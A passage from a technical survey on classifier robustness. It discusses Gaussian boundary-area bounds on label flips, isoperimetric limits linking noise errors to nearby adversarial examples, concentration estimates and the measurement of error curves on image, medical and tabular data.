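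Each class of a linear classifier with q labels is a region of this kind with k = q − 1, because its score must exceed the scores of the other q − 1 labels. With ten labels, the logarithmic bound on a class's boundary area is 4.1. Adding the areas of nine flat boundaries gives a smaller bound, 3.6, and the logarithmic bound is smaller only from k = 11. If the scores have no constant terms, all the boundaries pass through the origin and each class's boundary area is at most 1 for any number of labels. The bound on the overall flip rate uses half the sum of the classes' boundary areas, since every piece of boundary separates two classes. For ten labels without constant terms, this gives at most 40% at t = 0.1.

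A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nadimpalli and Pascale (2025), in *On the Maximal Gaussian Perimeter of Convex Sets, Revisited*, give two upper limits on the area of a convex region, 4d^(1/4) from Ball (1993) and a later refinement by Raič,

√(2/π) + 0.59 · (d^(1/4) − 1).

The table compares these limits with those for simpler regions. A box keeps each feature between a minimum and a maximum, so it has k = 2d faces. An example is a rule that passes a patient only if every test result is in its normal range.

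| Region | Area limit, d = 30 | d = 784 | Flip limit at t = 0.1, d = 30 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side of a linear boundary | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Box, from its number of faces | 4.9 | 5.8 | 39% | 47% |
| Any convex region (Raič) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 13% | 27% |
| Any convex region (Ball) | 9.4 | 21 | 75% | vacuous |

A box is convex, so Raič's limit also applies to it, and is tighter than the √(log k) bound at d = 30 and d = 784. The √(log k) bound starts from a larger constant but grows more slowly, so it is tighter for a box with 150,528 features, the number in a 224 by 224 colour photograph. There it limits the area to 7.0, compared with 11.8 for Raič's limit. Both limits are loose for typical boxes. A box with equal sides that contains half of the inputs has an area of 0.92 at d = 30 and 1.24 at d = 784, so the flip rate is at most 7.3%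 and 9.9%, respectively.

No better power of d is possible for convex regions in general. Nazarov (2003) found regions with areas of order d^(1/4) by intersecting about exp(√d) randomly oriented half-spaces (a half-space is everything on one side of a linear boundary), each with its boundary about d^(1/4) from the origin. At d = 784 that is about 10¹² half-spaces, so a region this bad is unlikely to arise by accident. Ivanisvili and Xie (2026), in *Grokability in five inequalities*, tuned the construction with help from the language model Grok. For large d, the largest possible area is now known to be between 0.31 and 0.59 times d^(1/4).

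The number of features matters less if their variances differ. According to *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets* (2026), Nazarov also showed that the largest convex area is of the order of the fourth root of Σ 1/λᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the data. If all the variances are 1, this root is d^(1/4). If 30 of 784 independent features have variance 1 and the rest have variance 100, it is 2.34, the same as for the 30 features alone, because noise of a given size rarely carries an input across a boundary in a direction in which the data are widely spread.

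Without convexity, the area can grow much faster. For a label that depends arbitrarily on k linear tests, *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) gives a limit of order k by adding up the areas of the k flat boundaries. With 32 such boundaries through the origin, the resulting flip limit at t = 0.1 exceeds 100%. An intermediate case is a rule that requires at least k of m linear tests to pass, with k at most m/2. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) limits the area of this rule's boundary to order k·√(log(m/k)).

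The boundary's area has no finite limit for arbitrary regions, even with one feature. If the label alternates between stripes 0.01 wide, the area is about 100, and the bound at t = 0.1 is about 800%. The true flip rate is about 50%, because the noise moves most inputs across many stripes.

### Noise that is simply added

Real noise usually adds to an input without shrinking it first. Adding Gaussian noise of scale σ to x is equivalent to replacing x by y with t = σ/√(1 + σ²) and then stretching the result by √(1 + σ²). The stretch has no effect on a linear boundary through the origin, but it can push inputs across a sphere. For a polynomial boundary of degree D, Kane limits the flip rate under added noise to

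D · (σ/π + (σ²/4) · √(d/π)).

The second term comes from the stretch and makes the limit depend on the dimension again. At σ = 0.1, the limit for a quadratic boundary is 7.9% at d = 30 and 14% at d = 784, and it is vacuous for a photograph with 150,528 features. The second term shrinks faster than the first as the noise gets fainter. At d = 784, it is smaller than the first when σ is below 0.08.

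### Inputs that are not Gaussian

When classes are well separated, few inputs lie near the boundary, so the Gaussian assumption can make the bound much too pessimistic. Suppose one feature decides the label, and its values form two equal clusters centred at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1. If the boundary is halfway between the clusters, noise with a tenth of the feature's overall standard deviation flips about 0.14% of the labels. A single Gaussian with the same overall standard deviation would give 3.2%. The assumption can also make the bound too optimistic if the data are concentrated near the boundary.

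Neeman gives a version of the bound for inputs distributed uniformly on a torus, where each feature wraps around like an angle. The constant is still √(2/π), but ordinary surface area replaces Γ. He adds that Ledoux's argument extends to all log-concave distributions, a class of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. For features that are always 0 or 1, Kane notes that the natural analogue of surface area can exceed the value expected from noise sensitivity by a factor of order √(log d), even for a linear classifier.

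### From flips to errors

Since the error can't rise by more than the flip rate, a classifier with a clean error of 5% and a flip rate of 3.2% has a corrupted error of at most 8.2%. This assumes that y keeps the correct label of x. If the correct label instead depends on the input's current position, as it would if y were a new patient and not a bad measurement of the old one, the error stays at its clean value for every t, because y has the same distribution as x. At t = 1, half the predictions of a linear classifier flip if its boundary passes through the origin, but its error is still the same as on clean inputs.

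### Boundaries of trained networks

Neeman's method for testing the area of a region needs only the labels. It draws pairs of Gaussian inputs and finds the fraction whose labels differ, then divides that fraction by √(2/π) times the size of the noise to estimate the boundary's area. With 10,000 pairs and a true flip rate of 3.2%, the standard error of the measured flip rate is about 0.2 percentage points in any dimension. The method can miss wiggles in the boundary that are much finer than the noise, but these hardly affect the flip rate. A more serious problem for an image classifier is that Gaussian inputs look like static, so the estimate would mostly describe parts of the boundary that no photograph comes near.

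In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure boundaries closer to the data. They draw random points around the training images, attack each one with a small perturbation and count how often the label changes. For a small enough perturbation, the share of points that it can push across the boundary is roughly proportional to the boundary's area in that region. The count is too low whenever the attack misses a nearby boundary.

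They applied the method to networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, varying the share of units switched off at random during training. Convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate, but the pattern for fully connected networks varied between tasks. The estimates are relative and not weighted by a Gaussian density, so they can't replace Γ in the bound.

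The d^(1/4) limit is unlikely to apply to such networks, because their decision regions do not appear to be convex. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of ResNet boundaries near 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, which the boundary of a convex region never does.

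## What errors in noise imply about the nearest error

Any region that holds a given share of the noisy inputs must have a boundary of at least a certain area. So if a classifier makes mistakes under noise, many noisy inputs must lie close to a mistake, whatever the shape of the error set. For Gaussian noise, it is known exactly how close they must lie. Researchers disagree much more about whether clean inputs must also lie close to a mistake.

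### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Add Gaussian noise of scale σ to an input, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. The inequality, in the form that Ford and colleagues use, applies when μ is below 1/2. The median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is then at most

−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when the error set is a half-space. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1 the limit is 0.23, so at least half of the noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error. This holds for every classifier and every dimension. Reducing the error rate raises the limit only slowly, to 0.31 at an error of 0.1% and 0.48 at one in a million.

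The name comes from a problem about fences. Of all regions in the plane with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter, so a thin strip around the edge adds the least area to it. For a Gaussian distribution, probability takes the place of area, and the region that gains least when it expands is a half-space. The share of noisy versions within distance r of an error is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ),

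which is the value for a half-space. It reaches 1/2 at r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and this gives the limit on the median.

One proof starts with a sphere in a very high dimension. The region that expands most slowly on it is a cap, the piece sliced off by a flat cut. If the sphere has the right radius, the first few coordinates of a random point on it are almost exactly independent normal variables. A cap perpendicular to one of these coordinates then corresponds to a half-space.

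The same expression appeared in the shift bound of Cohen and colleagues, where it is the largest error that one shift of length r can cause when applied to every noisy version. By the isoperimetric inequality, an attacker who chooses a separate shift for each noisy version can turn at least this share of them into errors. For a half-space, the best shift is the same for every noisy version, so the two quantities are equal.

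### Noisy inputs and clean inputs

For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Ford and colleagues give an example with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error 0.23 away in any dimension. Typical noise is shorter than this at d = 3, with a length of 0.17, but at d = 3072 its length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A 1% error rate under noise of that length therefore implies that a much smaller perturbation, in the right direction, always causes an error.

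For a nonlinear classifier, the inequality still holds for noisy inputs but doesn't limit how far the clean input is from the nearest error. Suppose the errors are all the points outside a sphere centred on the clean input. For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 and d = 3072, the sphere's radius must be 5.71. The median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error is then 0.17, within the inequality's limit of 0.23, but the clean input is 5.71 from the nearest error. The linear formula can also overestimate the clean input's distance, because a tiny region of errors right next to it would hardly change the error rate under noise. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether real networks follow the formula for clean inputs.

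### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested five image networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training). The other two classified ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and the other trained with noise. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy versions. By the linear formula, the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

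They searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back whenever it passes a set limit. Like other such searches, this one can overestimate the distance to that error.

Most results lay close to the linear prediction. But each plotted point is a median over 50 images, so the plots show less scatter than single images would. The adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula gives. Training with noise mainly raised the tolerable σ, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest error.

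The formula can be rough for single images. For a photograph of a panda and noise with σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network returned "miniature poodle" for 0.1% of noisy versions. The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were flat too, the network would label 38% of noisy versions "indri". For a CIFAR-10 image, the paper gives a "frog" rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, a predicted distance of 0.081 and a found distance of 0.159. The stated rate implies a predicted distance of 0.115, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong.

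In a second test, of the inequality itself, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy versions of each image, searched for an error near each version, and took the median distance. For all five networks, the medians were close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. Since the search overestimates distances, the true medians may be somewhat further below the maximum. Even so, the networks' error rates under noise already imply errors at about that distance, so a peculiar decision boundary isn't needed to explain them.

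A classifier can therefore keep errors far from most noisy images only if it almost never errs under noise, which is hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. When they trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1% under noise. For each of those images, half of all noisy versions lie within 0.31 of an error.

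The link between errors in noise and the nearest error also makes it possible to check claimed defences with little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on inputs with Gaussian noise. None improved accuracy. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only kept gradient-based searches from finding errors, without removing the errors.

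### An adversarially trained network for digits

An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits breaks the pattern. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinarily trained one:

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise on 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random smooth distortions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

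Under the linear formula, an input with a 21.8% error rate at σ = 0.3 has its nearest error only 0.23 away. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) cite an estimated average distance of 5.0 for this network, compared with 1.3 for their own ordinary convolutional network. They expect the true value to be somewhat below 5.0. Even so, adversarial training moved errors much farther from clean digits while making them more common under noise.

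Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. The network in effect rounds each pixel to black or white, which works on MNIST because nearly all of its pixels are already close to one or the other. If the threshold is 0.5, a change of 0.3 in every pixel has no effect. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes a black pixel past 0.5 about 5% of the time, which would corrupt some 37 of the 784 pixels. The boundary is therefore far from a plane, and the linear formula fails. The isoperimetric inequality still holds because it concerns only the noisy digits.

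### Two concentric spheres

Nobody knows the exact distribution of clean photographs, so no exact theorem can relate the error rate on them to the distance to the nearest error. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues therefore invented a problem with a known distribution. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Both spheres are equally likely, and inputs are spread evenly over each.

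A sphere of radius 1.15 separates the classes, with every input 0.15 away from it. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million inputs with d = 500, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test inputs. They then searched only on the inner sphere, where the correct label could not change, and still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

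The theorem says that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d.

The proof again uses caps, because no other region of the same area is farther, on average, from the rest of the sphere. One coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so a cap with 1% of the area begins about 2.33/√d above the equator, or 0.10 at d = 500. The classifier would have to cut its error from 1% to about two in a million to double the average distance.

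Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three kinds on anywhere from 1,000 inputs to an unlimited supply. At every stage where the error was large enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters showed nearly the same relation between error and distance as a much simpler network with a single hidden layer of squaring units.

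The simpler network shows how a tiny error rate can coexist with nearby errors. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, with z a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every input correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million inputs, 325 coefficients were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure in the same paper gives 394 coefficients outside the range and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.) An input along an axis with αᵢ above 1 gets the wrong label. A random input spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small offset each other.

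With unlimited training data, the same network learned coefficients that were all in the correct range, and it then made no errors. In this problem, a small remaining error rate therefore causes nearby errors, which disappear only when that rate reaches zero.

### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, move closer to photographs by assuming that a generator produces them. A generator is a function that turns a random vector z into an image, and z has k independent standard normal components. Suppose that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, and that the classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images. Then the share of images whose label a perturbation of length η or less can change is at least

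1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the data are scaled so that images are about as long as their vectors z, a typical image has length √k. So for L = 1 and k = 100, a perturbation a fifth as long as the image is enough for 83% of images.

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to z instead of to the image. The vectors with other labels form a set with probability of at least 1/2, so expanding this set by a modest distance covers nearly all of the probability. The generator then turns a short step in z into a small change in the image. Because the bound concerns changes of label and doesn't require classification errors, it also limits a perfect classifier.

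That generality makes the assumption strong. If a short, smooth path connects every image to an image of another class, some images along the path must be ambiguous to people too. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi accept this and conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very large k can't accurately model natural images.

They trained generators with k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and compared the bound with several networks. The table gives the perturbation that suffices for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the average length of an image or of z:

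| Data and type of perturbation | Upper bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, change in z | 0.016 | 0.0061–0.0066 |
| SVHN, change to another generated image | 0.36 | 0.031–0.033 |
| SVHN, any change in the image | 0.36 | 0.0039–0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, change in z | 0.016 | 0.0025–0.0036 |
| CIFAR-10, change to another generated image | 0.10 | 0.0048–0.0083 |
| CIFAR-10, any change in the image | 0.10 | 0.0002–0.002 |

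For changes in z, the networks come within a factor of about 2.5 to 6.4 of the bound. For arbitrary changes in the image, the gap is a factor of at least 25, and it exceeds 400 for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. Some of this gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness. Better classifiers could close the rest, and the best CIFAR-10 result in the last row comes from adversarial training.

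### Measured concentration

The theorems about spheres and generators depend on concentration, the property that any set with noticeable probability lies close to almost all inputs. Real datasets may not have this property, and Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence that MNIST does not. They took the 1% of images at one end of the direction in which the images vary most. If a classifier's mistakes were exactly those images, the average distance from a digit to the nearest mistake would be 6.59. Their ordinary network has a lower error, 0.7%, but an average distance of only 1.3.

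Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general method. They define intrinsic robustness as the largest share of inputs that can be out of an attacker's reach when the classifier's error is at least α and the perturbation size is fixed. To estimate it, they search for a set that contains a share α of the data and that an attacker can reach from as few other inputs as possible. They restrict the search to simple shapes, such as unions of balls, so that a result on a sample also holds for new data. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of shapes and the sample size grow together at suitable rates, but their practical search may miss the best set.

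Mahloujifar and colleagues found that the best robustly trained networks of 2019 fell far short of the estimated limit in most settings of the image benchmarks they tried. They conclude that concentration can't be the only reason for nearby errors.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched over half-spaces instead and found still better sets. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 in each feature, they raised the estimated intrinsic robustness from about 82% to above 93%. They also extended the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian data that are wider in some directions than in others. For Euclidean distance, the largest standard deviation replaces σ. If it is 10 and all others are 1, an error set with 1% of the probability can be a median distance of 23 away, compared with 2.3 when all are 1. The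 sphere theorem is too pessimistic for digits because MNIST is stretched in this way and a sphere is not.

These estimates show that a suitable error set exists, but not that any training method can produce a classifier with those errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that standard concentration ignores the labels and so misstates the realistic limit. The images at one end of MNIST's widest direction are convenient for the calculation, but nothing suggests that they are the hardest to classify, and a classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would be unusual. If real mistakes occur where labels are doubtful, and doubtful images are scattered among the others, less robustness is achievable than the estimates suggest. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports the same gap between theory and trained models and concludes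 that other factors may also contribute to it.

The measurements of concentration do not contradict the results of Ford and colleagues for noisy inputs, because the measurements were made on clean images, whose distribution is far from Gaussian. The noise added to those inputs is exactly Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction, so the inequality applies to it in full.

### Data confined to small regions

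Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask which distributions allow a robust classifier to exist. Their inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Suppose that some classifier has an error of at most δ even when an attacker may move every input by ε. Then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most

C · exp(−dε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

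This is because inputs within ε of the edge of this region are vulnerable, and in high dimension the layer near the edge contains almost all of the volume. Removing a layer of thickness 0.1 leaves at most 74% of the volume for safe inputs at d = 3 and about 10⁻³⁴ of it at d = 784. One exception is a very unbalanced problem. If 95% of the images show dogs, a classifier that always returns "dog" is robust with an error of 5%, and C is so large that the theorem requires little.

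Two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues require the classes to be separated, in addition to having a small volume. Each class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier with an error of at most δ + γ under perturbations of length ε. It assigns each label to all points within ε of that class's set, after removing the overlaps.

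Their example shows how an earlier impossibility theorem can fail to constrain such data. On a sphere of radius 1, the first class consists of points whose distances from a fixed point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The theorem's bound has the maximum density of a class as a factor, and that density is infinite here, so the bound is vacuous. A flat boundary between the classes works well. A perturbation of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it and, at d = 784, almost none of the second. If the classes are equally common, the error under attack is about 5%.

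The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists for such data, but does not in general give a way to find it. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are concentrated in this sense, since people recognise them reliably despite small perturbations. Their results are compatible with the impossibility theorems, which apply to more evenly spread data.

### Stable under noise, unstable under attack

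If errors lie so close to most inputs, it may seem odd that random noise so rarely finds them. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the paradox of apparent stability. They consider an input at distance m from a flat boundary and a random perturbation drawn evenly from a ball of radius r, with r at least m. The probability that it changes the label is at most

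½ · (1 − m²/r²)^(d/2).

At d = 3072, this is about 10⁻⁷ for noise ten times as long as the shortest label-changing perturbation, and 27% for noise 50 times as long.

Sutton and colleagues fix the length of the noise, so errors become rarer as d grows, as in Kůrková's bound. Ford and colleagues fix σ instead, so the error rate of a linear classifier does not depend on d.

Sutton and colleagues also show that the paradox can occur in a highly accurate classifier. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are a distance of 2m apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. With m = 0.05 and d = 10,000, the classifier mislabels at most about two inputs in a million. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change the label of all but about two in a million, yet a random perturbation of length 0.5 has at most a 0.4% chance of leading to a wrong label. The balls overlap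 heavily, but in high dimension nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so most inputs are about 0.05 from the boundary.

Random testing can miss the nearby errors only because the margin m separates the classes. In a second model, the two classes are halves of a single ball and touch at the boundary. Typical inputs are about 1/√d from the boundary, and the component of the noise towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so for noise of length 0.1 the flip rate stays near 3% however large d becomes, as for the Gaussian inputs in the section on boundary area.

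In their experiments, Sutton and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to distinguish pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and they also tested two standard ImageNet networks. They attacked each correctly classified image along a single direction, the gradient of the loss, with perturbations of length up to 5. If the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to a stated multiple of its length. The last three columns give the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 caused a mistake:

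| Test data | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The figures for the first three datasets are medians over pairs of classes. An image counts if the classifier makes even one mistake in 2,000 draws, so these figures are not error rates under noise. The 40.6% for CIFAR-10 is compatible with an average error rate as low as 0.02% on those images.

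The results support the paradox but do not fit a flat boundary at the measured distance. At ten times that distance, such a boundary would produce at least one mistake on about 99% of the Fashion-MNIST images and almost none of the CIFAR-10 images. The attack is one likely cause of the mismatch, because it tries a single direction and so overestimates the distance. If it overestimated the CIFAR-10 distance by a factor of two, correcting this would raise the flat-boundary prediction from almost none of the images to nearly all of them.

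Sutton and colleagues conclude that using random noise to detect attacks or certify against them takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. That is true for finding errors with noise of a fixed length, but randomised smoothing uses a fixed σ. If the error rate at that σ is 1%, a hundred noisy copies contain one mistake on average in any dimension.

Sutton and colleagues also conclude that training with noise does little against attacks and greatly reduces accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improves robustness. They may disagree partly because they measure robustness differently. Sutton and colleagues count an image as vulnerable if any perturbation up to length 5 along the gradient changes its label. If the distance to the nearest error increased from 0.2 to 0.6, their count would therefore stay the same, but Ford and colleagues would record a threefold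 improvement.

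## Measured error curves in images, medicine, tables, text and sound

Anyone with a labelled test set can measure a classifier's error curve, but the result depends on how many noise draws they take, what units they measure the noise in and what they divide the error by. Two valid studies that make different choices can rank the same classifiers differently.

### Noise draws and confidence limits

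A measured error rate depends on which inputs are in the test set and on the random noise applied to them. For 1,000 inputs with one noisy copy each and an error of 10%, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. Testing more noisy copies of the same inputs shrinks the standard error towards zero if every input fails 10% of the time, but has no effect if a tenth of the inputs always fail and the rest never do. In that second case, only a larger test set reduces the standard error.

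*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives each accuracy a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and so remains valid for small counts. Levene and Harris's network makes 21 mistakes on 1,000 clean digits, which gives an interval of 1.3% to 3.2% for the error rate. It makes four mistakes on 142 breast-cancer cases, which gives an interval of about 0.8% to 7%.

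A change in error can be measured more precisely than these intervals suggest, because the same inputs are tested with and without noise. Suppose that noise raises the error on 10,000 images from 5% to 8%, and that the classifier goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 5% of them. The standard error of the rise is then 0.22 points, compared with 0.35 if the clean and noisy images were different sets.

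Estimating an error curve for a single input takes many more noisy copies. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* finds that small image networks need about 10,000 copies per image before the estimated flip probability settles. Running that many through a ResNet-18 for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images took 1 hour and 41 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The same paper derives two faster estimates from the formula for a linear classifier. The Taylor estimator treats each boundary as flat and divides the score difference by the length of that difference's gradient to get the distance to the boundary. It then puts this distance into the normal distribution function. With several labels, it uses a multivariate normal distribution so that noise that crosses two boundaries counts only once. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator does the same after averaging the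 score differences and gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Averaging the score over many noisy copies of the input improves the error estimate when the boundary is curved. In the earlier example, the input is inside a sphere of radius 100, at distance 1 from the boundary, with σ = 0.5 and d = 784, and the true error is 49%. If the score is a quadratic function that is zero on the sphere, the Taylor estimate is 2.2%, close to the value for a flat boundary. The MMSE estimate, which uses the average score, is 49% because that average includes the effect of the curvature.

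On the ResNet-18, both estimates were most accurate for small σ, and the MMSE estimator was the better of the two. It needed only five noisy copies per image. The 50 images took 41 seconds with the MMSE estimator and 8 seconds with the Taylor estimator, so they were about 150 and 760 times faster than sampling. (The paper's text gives much smaller factors, 17 and 35, which don't match its own table of runtimes.)

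A network's confidence is a poor substitute for estimated robustness, since it doesn't depend on σ. In one test, a small network learned to tell images with high estimated robustness from images with low robustness and was right 92% of the time. When the images were sorted by confidence instead, it was right 58% of the time. The images with low robustness tended to show objects in neutral colours against a similar background.

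### Units, severity levels and denominators

The same σ can mean different amounts of noise in different studies. Ford and colleagues add noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, while Levene and Harris multiply σ by each pixel's standard deviation, so a pixel that is black in every digit receives no noise. On MNIST, noise with σ = 0.15 has a typical length of 4.2 in Ford and colleagues' units but at most 2.1 in Levene and Harris's, because pixel values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

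Severity levels are hard to compare across types of corruption because level 3 fog and level 3 blur have no common unit. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) keeps each benchmark's levels but adds a measured degradation strength to each level, so researchers can compare results across benchmarks. It applies this approach to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them.

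The highest levels may also destroy the information that the label depends on. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on ImageNet-C. Accuracy fell visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise and from level 4 under shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light. The largest drop came at level 5, but *SwordBench* excludes that level from its main experiments because the corruption often hides the object. If an error curve includes such images, its height depends partly on how many of them nobody could label.

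A study may divide the corrupted error by the clean error or by the error of a reference classifier. This makes different datasets easier to plot together, but the result depends on the denominator as well as the effect of noise.

### Three tests of a bound

A measured error curve can show whether a bound holds, how close it is to the measured error, and whether it predicts which classifier or dataset degrades fastest. If a correctly proved bound fails, the data or the network must violate one of its assumptions, such as Gaussian inputs or a flat decision boundary.

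How close a bound is to the measured errors is separate from how well it ranks classifiers. A bound that is ten times the measured error for every classifier is a poor safety limit but would rank them perfectly. A bound within one percentage point of every measured error can't reliably rank classifiers whose errors differ by half a point. A bound that depends only on σ and d can't rank classifiers of the same images at all, because it gives the same value for each.

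### Levene and Harris's five datasets

Levene and Harris increased σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they drew noise repeatedly and estimated the level that the average score stays below with 95% probability. They used the Brier score for the three classification tasks and the mean squared error for two regressions, which predict a number instead of a label. They divided each estimated level by the score on clean inputs, so every curve starts at 1.

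They fitted each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped function often used for growth:

f(σ) = D + (A − D) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

A is the curve's upper limit, D its lower limit, b its steepness and c the value of σ at which it rises fastest. The table covers the runs in which every numeric feature received noise. The values at σ = 1 follow from the fitted parameters. The index is Levene and Harris's own measure of robustness, and a higher value means a more robust classifier.

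| Data | Features with noise | Clean score | σ at which score doubles | Multiple at σ = 1 | Fitted ceiling | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer mortality (regression) | 1 | 10.2 | 0.055 | 94 | 242 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination (regression) | 1 | 12.8 | 0.073 | 52 | 93 | 0.66 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.0137 | 0.15 | 29 | 31 | 0.17 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.0203 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | at most 9 of 28 | 0.1059 | above 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.28 |

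The number of features alone does not determine how soon a score doubles. The scores for the two regressions, which have one feature each, double at the lowest noise levels, before the score for MNIST, which has 784. Breast cancer and heart disease have almost the same number of features, but one score doubles at σ = 0.30 and the other has not doubled at σ = 1. Among the three classifiers, the score doubles sooner when more features receive noise, but the datasets also differ in their networks, sample sizes and, above all, clean scores.

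The clean score explains much of the heart-disease result. A classifier that gives two labels 50% each has a Brier score of 0.25, only 2.4 times the clean heart-disease score, so doubling the clean score would bring the classifier close to guessing. This ratio is 12 for breast cancer and, with ten equally likely labels, 33 for MNIST. The three ratios are close to the fitted ceilings of 2.2, 10 and 31, so the height of each curve mainly reflects how good the classifier was without noise. At σ = 1 the breast-cancer score has risen fivefold to about 0.105, about the same as the clean heart-disease score.

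Levene and Harris tested both regressions on the same 31 points they had used for training, so the clean errors may be too low and the multiples too high. The only input for cancer mortality is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020. These years have a standard deviation of about nine, so noise of about half a year is enough to double the squared error. Levene and Harris include the two datasets as a proof of concept.

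### How well the Gompertz curves fit

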